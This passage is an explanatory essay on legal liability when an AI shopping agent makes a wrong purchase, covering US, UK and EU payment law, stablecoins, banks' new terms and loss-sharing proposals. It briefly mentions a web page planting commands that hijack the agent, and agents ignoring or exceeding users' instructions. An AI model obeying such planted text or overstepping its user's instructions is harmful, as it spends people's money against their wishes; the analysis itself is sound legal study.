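The parent has a better case when somebody attacks the agent. A thief who steals her login from the provider and uses it himself didn't get it from her, and the exclusion doesn't cover someone who obtained the access device by fraud or robbery. If he instead plants a command on a web page for the agent to follow, he never has the login, and a court would have to decide whether he or the agent "initiated" the transfer. The Consumer Bankers Association lists compromised agents among the unanswered questions.

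The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. This helps a customer who says she never connected an agent, but it helps less if she admits connecting one and complains only about what it bought.

### What notice to the bank changes

Suppose the agent buys the wrong ticket for $600 on Monday. On Tuesday the parent phones her bank and withdraws the agent's authority, but the agent still has her login and buys another $600 ticket on Wednesday. She bears the cost of Monday's ticket, but the bank should bear the cost of Wednesday's. If she had only disconnected the agent in the provider's app, and the disconnection failed, she might have lost the full $1,200 for both tickets.

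*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains that a customer can give notice in person, by phone or in writing. The notice takes effect once she has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if the right employee never receives the message. Someone else can give notice for her, though the bank may ask for proof that she agreed. A provider that discovered a flaw in its model could perhaps use this rule to give notice for thousands of users at once, if it already had their permission.

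How soon she tells the bank also affects how much she loses to a thief. Suppose she learns on Monday that someone has stolen her login, but doesn't tell the bank until Friday. If the thief bought his $600 ticket on Tuesday, she loses at most $50, because he acted within two business days of her discovery. If he bought it on Thursday, she could lose $500, provided the bank shows that an earlier report would have stopped him. If she still hasn't reported the theft 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first theft, she can be liable for any amount the thief takes from then until she reports it, provided an earlier report would have prevented those transfers.

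A business has less protection. Goodwin explains that state law lets a bank and its business customer agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment even if nobody authorised it.

### US credit cards

Under the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z, a credit cardholder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines this as use that doesn't benefit the cardholder, by someone else "who does not have actual, implied, or apparent authority for such use".

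Apparent authority depends on what outsiders see, so the parent's private instruction to avoid nonrefundable fares makes no difference once she has connected her card to an agent and let it shop. She therefore probably bears the $600 loss under Regulation Z too.

In a case published by FindLaw, a federal appeal court noted that state or other applicable law decides whether apparent authority exists. An employee had charged purchases to her firm's American Express card without the firm's permission, and the court held that the firm could give her apparent authority by repeatedly paying the bills without complaint. By the same reasoning, a user who pays an agent's card bills for months without checking them could find it harder to dispute the next one.

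With a credit card, the parent can also dispute a purchase that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin notes that if she succeeds, the merchant in practice bears the loss, not the bank. The airline would answer that it provided the flight the agent ordered. Her claim would be much stronger if the airline's page had shown the wrong date.

### Britain and the EU

Under British and EU payment law, liability depends first on whether the customer consented to the payment in a form agreed with her bank. Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 implemented the EU's second Payment Services Directive and remain close to it. If the customer didn't consent, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, though she may have to bear the first £35 in Britain or €50 in the EU if someone used a stolen card or login. She can lose the whole amount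 if she was grossly negligent with her security details or deliberately broke the rules for protecting them.

For most online payments, the bank must check at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and possession of the customer's phone. The check must tie the customer's approval to a particular amount and payee, but it doesn't cover what she is buying. If the parent confirms a $600 payment to the airline on her phone, she has authorised it, even if the bank's screen never shows the travel date.

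If the agent pays with her login and she never sees the payment, it's less certain who bears the loss. She could say she didn't consent. The bank could answer that she consented through the agent, or that handing over her login was gross negligence. The bank would have to prove either claim, and a record showing that someone used the right login isn't necessarily enough. Le Recul's *Agent IA et fraude bancaire* (2026) describes the same problem in France, where the right to a refund depends on consent and the law hasn't settled how that applies to agents.

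Both systems have a refund rule that would help with some overspending. A customer who authorised a card payment without agreeing to an exact amount can ask for her money back within eight weeks if the seller took more than she could reasonably have expected. The parent might use this if an airline charged an unexpected $1,500 under an open permission, but it wouldn't help with a normally priced ticket for the wrong weekend. The 14-day right to cancel many online purchases wouldn't help with that ticket either, because it doesn't cover flights.

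Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. The rules are written for fraud that deceives a person, so they may not cover a customer if only their agent was deceived.

In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which would extend refunds to customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, a common kind of fraud. The extension doesn't address mistakes made by a customer's own software when no fraud is involved.

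### Stablecoins

If the agent pays in a stablecoin, the transfer is usually final. There may be no card company to hear a dispute, and it is unclear whether Regulation E applies. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed an interpretation that would have extended the regulation to stablecoins, but it withdrew the proposal in May.

The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may choose payment methods that give users less protection. Suppose the airline offers a 2 per cent discount for paying in stablecoins, which takes $12 off the $600 ticket. If a credit card would have let the parent recover the full $600, the discount is worthwhile only if the chance that she will need to recover it is below 2 per cent. An agent told only to find the lowest price would accept the discount regardless of that risk.

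### Where the answer changes

This table shows who would probably bear the $600, assuming the parent reports the problem promptly:

| Payment method | Model misreads the date | Agent ignores her instruction | Web page hijacks the agent | Thief uses payment details stolen from the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US debit card or bank transfer | Parent | Parent, unless she had already notified the bank | Unsettled | Bank, except for up to $50 |
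| US credit card | Parent, unless a dispute with the airline succeeds | Probably the parent | Unsettled | Card company, except for up to $50 |
| UK or EU card or bank transfer | Parent if she approved the payment; otherwise probably the parent | Parent if she approved it; otherwise unsettled | Unsettled | Bank, except for up to £35 or €50, unless she was grossly negligent |
| Stablecoin | Parent | Parent | Parent | Parent |

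Payment law protects the parent most against theft and least against her own agent's mistakes. Approving the purchase may also weaken her claim, because the bank can use the approval as evidence of consent even if she overlooked the date.

The provider doesn't appear in the table because these rules mainly divide losses between customers, banks and sellers. The parent would need a separate claim against the provider. Goodwin expects such cases to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that she had implicitly asked for a connection she could make.

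Few people would go to court over $600. Many providers' terms require private arbitration and bar users from joining a class action, so people at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many users would pursue small claims. Liability caps in providers' terms could also leave the parent with much less than the ticket price.

### Banks' new terms

In November 2026 Citi added a section on outside AI agents to its online banking agreement, warning customers not to use them. If a customer gives one access anyway, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised by her. She is responsible if the agent misinterprets her instructions, does something unintended or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". Citi accepts no duty to check whether a payment conflicts with her instructions to the agent.

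Under the agreement, if a login that the customer gave to an agent reaches somebody else, Citi will also treat that person's actions as authorised by the customer. This section of the agreement doesn't apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

Other banks have made similar changes. 송 reports that PNC changed its terms on 18 November and that Citizens emailed its customers a warning. Wells Fargo's new terms, effective from 24 November, treat an AI agent as the customer's representative and apply to transactions the customer did not want or intend. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) describes warnings from the three largest banks. Citi told reporters it wanted customers to understand the risks and their responsibility for what their agents do.

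These terms can't override Regulation E. Benton, a regulatory specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, writes that a bank cannot use an agreement to make a consumer liable for more than the regulation allows. Nor can it increase her liability because she was careless, for example by writing her PIN on her card.

The clause on misread instructions may therefore change little, since the parent would probably bear that loss anyway. The clause on leaked logins is harder to defend. If a thief stole the parent's login from the provider and took $600, Regulation E would probably limit her loss to $50, while Citi's wording would leave her with the full $600. A court would apply the regulation, but a customer who reads the clause may assume she has no claim and never complain.

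Regulators have started to examine banks' liability policies for AI agents, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was considering whether major banks were shifting losses unfairly. Federal banking agencies left agents out of their guidance for much of the year, while state attorneys general urged Congress to address AI agents, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). Lawyers who spoke to Law360 for *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect lawsuits, which may settle the meaning of "person" before Congress does.

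### Card-network rules and voluntary guarantees

Card networks can move faster than lawmakers because they set their own rules by contract. The major US networks already promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised transactions, while federal law caps their liability at $50. Benton notes that if a bank writes this promise into a customer's account agreement, it can't hold her liable for more. But the promise covers unauthorised transactions, so it does little for a parent whose agent had permission to buy a ticket and chose the wrong one.

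Goodwin reports that Visa now requires companies to register if they offer payments made by agents. They must verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what she delegated and keep detailed records. A company that complies will probably avoid Visa's fines, but a user can still claim that its agent exceeded her instructions. The records could help either side in that dispute, much as signed mandates could.

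American Express has a programme called Agent Purchase Protection, which Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* describes as extending the company's safeguards to purchases that agents make. The company pairs it with a framework that records a cardholder's intent, spending limits and preferred sellers. These records should make it easier to tell when an agent has exceeded its instructions. The programme would be most valuable if it also covered cases where an agent misreads an instruction, such as "the last weekend in July".

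The Consumer Bankers Association wants the industry to write similar rules for everyone involved, including the companies that develop agents. Its members have an interest in such rules, since customers usually call their bank first when a payment goes wrong, and network rules could let the bank pass the cost on. The association argued in January that new laws were unlikely in the short term and might be unnecessary.

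### Who should pay

The best reason to leave the loss with the user is that she chose the agent, decided what it could do and knows what she meant. She can also avoid some losses by telling the agent to ask for her approval or book refundable fares. Making her bear the loss is also easy to administer and gives nobody a reason to falsely claim a misunderstanding. But she can't test or repair the model. Congress also chose not to make consumers bear every loss they could have avoided with more care when it passed a 1978 law on electronic payments, which the Consumer Bankers Association credits with giving people the confidence to pay electronically.

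The provider has the original request and controls the software that misread it, so it will often be able to prevent the mistake at the lowest cost. It can also spread the losses across its users. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million users each book one $600 flight a year and the model misreads 1 per cent of the requests. The losses come to $6 million, or 50 cents a month per user. A user would probably prefer paying that to a 1 per cent chance of losing $600. The main difficulty is distinguishing honest complaints from changes of plan. If another 3 per cent of users falsely claimed that the agent had chosen the wrong date, the cost would rise to $2 a month. An open-source agent may also have no company behind it to cover the losses.

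Banks already investigate disputes and have money to pay claims, so a user would have one familiar place to go. They can also refuse suspicious payments. But PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. It therefore couldn't have caught the wrong weekend. Suppose the million users all bank with one institution that has 10 million customers, and it spreads the $6 million evenly among them. The nine million who don't use agents would pay $5.4 million. A bank that had to cover these mistakes would also have a stronger reason to block agents.

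An airline can sometimes reduce the loss more cheaply than anyone else, although making it bear the loss seems unfair when it delivered exactly what the agent ordered. If it learns of the mistake three weeks before departure and resells the seat for $450, the parent has lost $600, but the parent and the airline together have lost only $150. Requiring sellers to cancel agents' mistaken orders and keep only enough of the payment to cover their actual losses would reduce waste. It would also shrink the discount that travellers get for committing early, and a cottage owner with one property may not find another guest. Goodwin adds that large merchants can make agent platforms accept the risk by contract, while small ones often can't.

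These objections suggest dividing the loss according to what went wrong. If the agent misread an instruction, the user could pay the first $50 of the loss and the provider the rest. A seller that ignored a signed limit would bear the loss it caused, and so would a bank that kept accepting payments after the customer withdrew the agent's authority. For the $600 ticket, the parent would lose $50 and the provider $550, unless the airline could resell the seat.

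Britain's rules on bank-transfer fraud show that companies can share losses without arguing over every case. The sending and receiving banks each pay half of the reimbursement, even if one of them could have done more to stop the fraud. An equal split is crude, but it gives both banks a reason to prevent fraud, and the customer doesn't have to wait while the banks decide who was at fault.

Dividing the loss according to who caused the mistake is fairer, but somebody has to establish the cause. If an investigator needs two hours at $50 an hour to compare the parent's request with the agent's records and the airline's order, the $100 may be worth paying for a $600 ticket. For a $40 grocery order, refunding the parent without asking who was at fault would cost less than investigating, at least until she had made several such claims.
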